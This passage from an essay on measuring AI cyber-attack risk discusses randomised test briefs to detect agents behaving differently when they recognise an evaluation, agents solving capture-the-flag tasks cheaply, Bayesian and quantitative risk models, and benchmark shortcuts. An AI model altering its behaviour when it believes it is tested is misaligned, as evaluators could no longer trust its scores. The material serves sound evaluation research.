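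The evaluator can avoid this problem by running the same networks with two briefs, one of which openly describes an exercise, and assigning the briefs at random. If the brief changes which targets the agent chooses or when it gives up, the score depends partly on what the agent believes about the test. If nothing changes, either the belief doesn't matter or the agent recognized the test whichever brief it got. The evaluator can also remove signs of artificiality, such as machines with no ordinary files, and see whether the results change. All of these runs should stay inside the sandbox, however real the brief makes the network seem.

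### From a score to a risk

Even a sound planning score measures only what an agent can do in a test. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that risk also depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much harm results. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid defenses.

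One of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's examples is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal money or logins. Language models write such messages well, yet the FBI did not record a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the messages was probably not what held criminals back. They acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

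Sperisen and colleagues' June 2026 study for RAND provides contrary evidence. In RAND's earlier experiment, people with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person did little more than deal with unresponsive processes.

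Unlike an ordinary score, the RAND study measures two of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's reasons for adoption, cost and required expertise. But the tasks supplied the target and had no active defender, so they are weak evidence about planning a campaign. The researchers say that future tests probably need active defenders. They also conclude that unskilled people may soon be able to break into many unpatched systems, if they can't already, which seems plausible for systems like those in the tasks.

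Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that ability isn't the same as risk still holds, but their evidence of low adoption is out of date. The hacker in the Reuters case broke into the sites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000. We no longer have to infer from a test score that criminals might use AI agents for that kind of attack.

### Test results in a Bayesian network

A *Bayesian network* is one way to combine test scores with other evidence about risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network represents each uncertain factor as a node, with arrows showing which factors influence others. Each node has probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When evidence about one node arrives, a program updates the probabilities of the others.

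Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that a model can plan a campaign. An attack succeeds 20 percent of the time if the model can plan and 5 percent if it can't. Before any test, the chance of success is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5 percent. The model then passes a planning test that 80 percent of capable models pass. How much this should change our estimate depends on how many incapable models pass too:

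| Incapable models that pass | Chance that this model can plan | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 14% |
| 50%, because of shortcuts | 41% | 11% |

The model's score is the same in both rows, but it is weaker evidence of planning ability when many models can pass without planning. Checks for shortcuts and recall therefore directly affect the risk estimate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of this kind, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies four quantities:

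yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The researchers first estimated these quantities for a world without significant use of AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) similarly asked for the chance that each step of an attack would succeed if the earlier steps had. Murray and colleagues gave each estimate a range and sampled repeatedly from those ranges to calculate the spread of possible harm.

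In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the estimated risk. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Planning could affect several parts of the formula. Better target choice could increase the harm per attack, and an AI that runs campaigns with little human attention could increase the number of attempts. But Murray and colleagues based their estimates on Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities), and neither benchmark tests target choice. They also sometimes assumed that reconnaissance always succeeds and let its quality affect the odds of later steps instead. In their models, an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. If each route has a 10 percent chance of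 success, an attacker who can try a second independent route after the first fails has a 19 percent chance overall. The experts could allow for this in their estimates, but the two benchmarks don't measure how often an AI would find the second route.

Milner and colleagues found no sign of an attack or valid reasoning behind 31 percent of the flags that agents recovered on Cybench, the highest share among their four benchmarks. Murray and colleagues measure an AI's overall ability by the hardest task it can solve, so one exposed flag on a difficult task could make the AI look much more capable than it is.

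Checking the final risk estimate is harder than checking the score. Jackson and colleagues note that no objective data exist on when AI cyber risk becomes intolerable. They suggest testing whether a network predicts new incidents from what was known beforehand, with GTG-1002 as one test case. For a planning score, evaluators would record a forecast before the next campaign becomes public, then check whether attackers with high-scoring models chose better targets.
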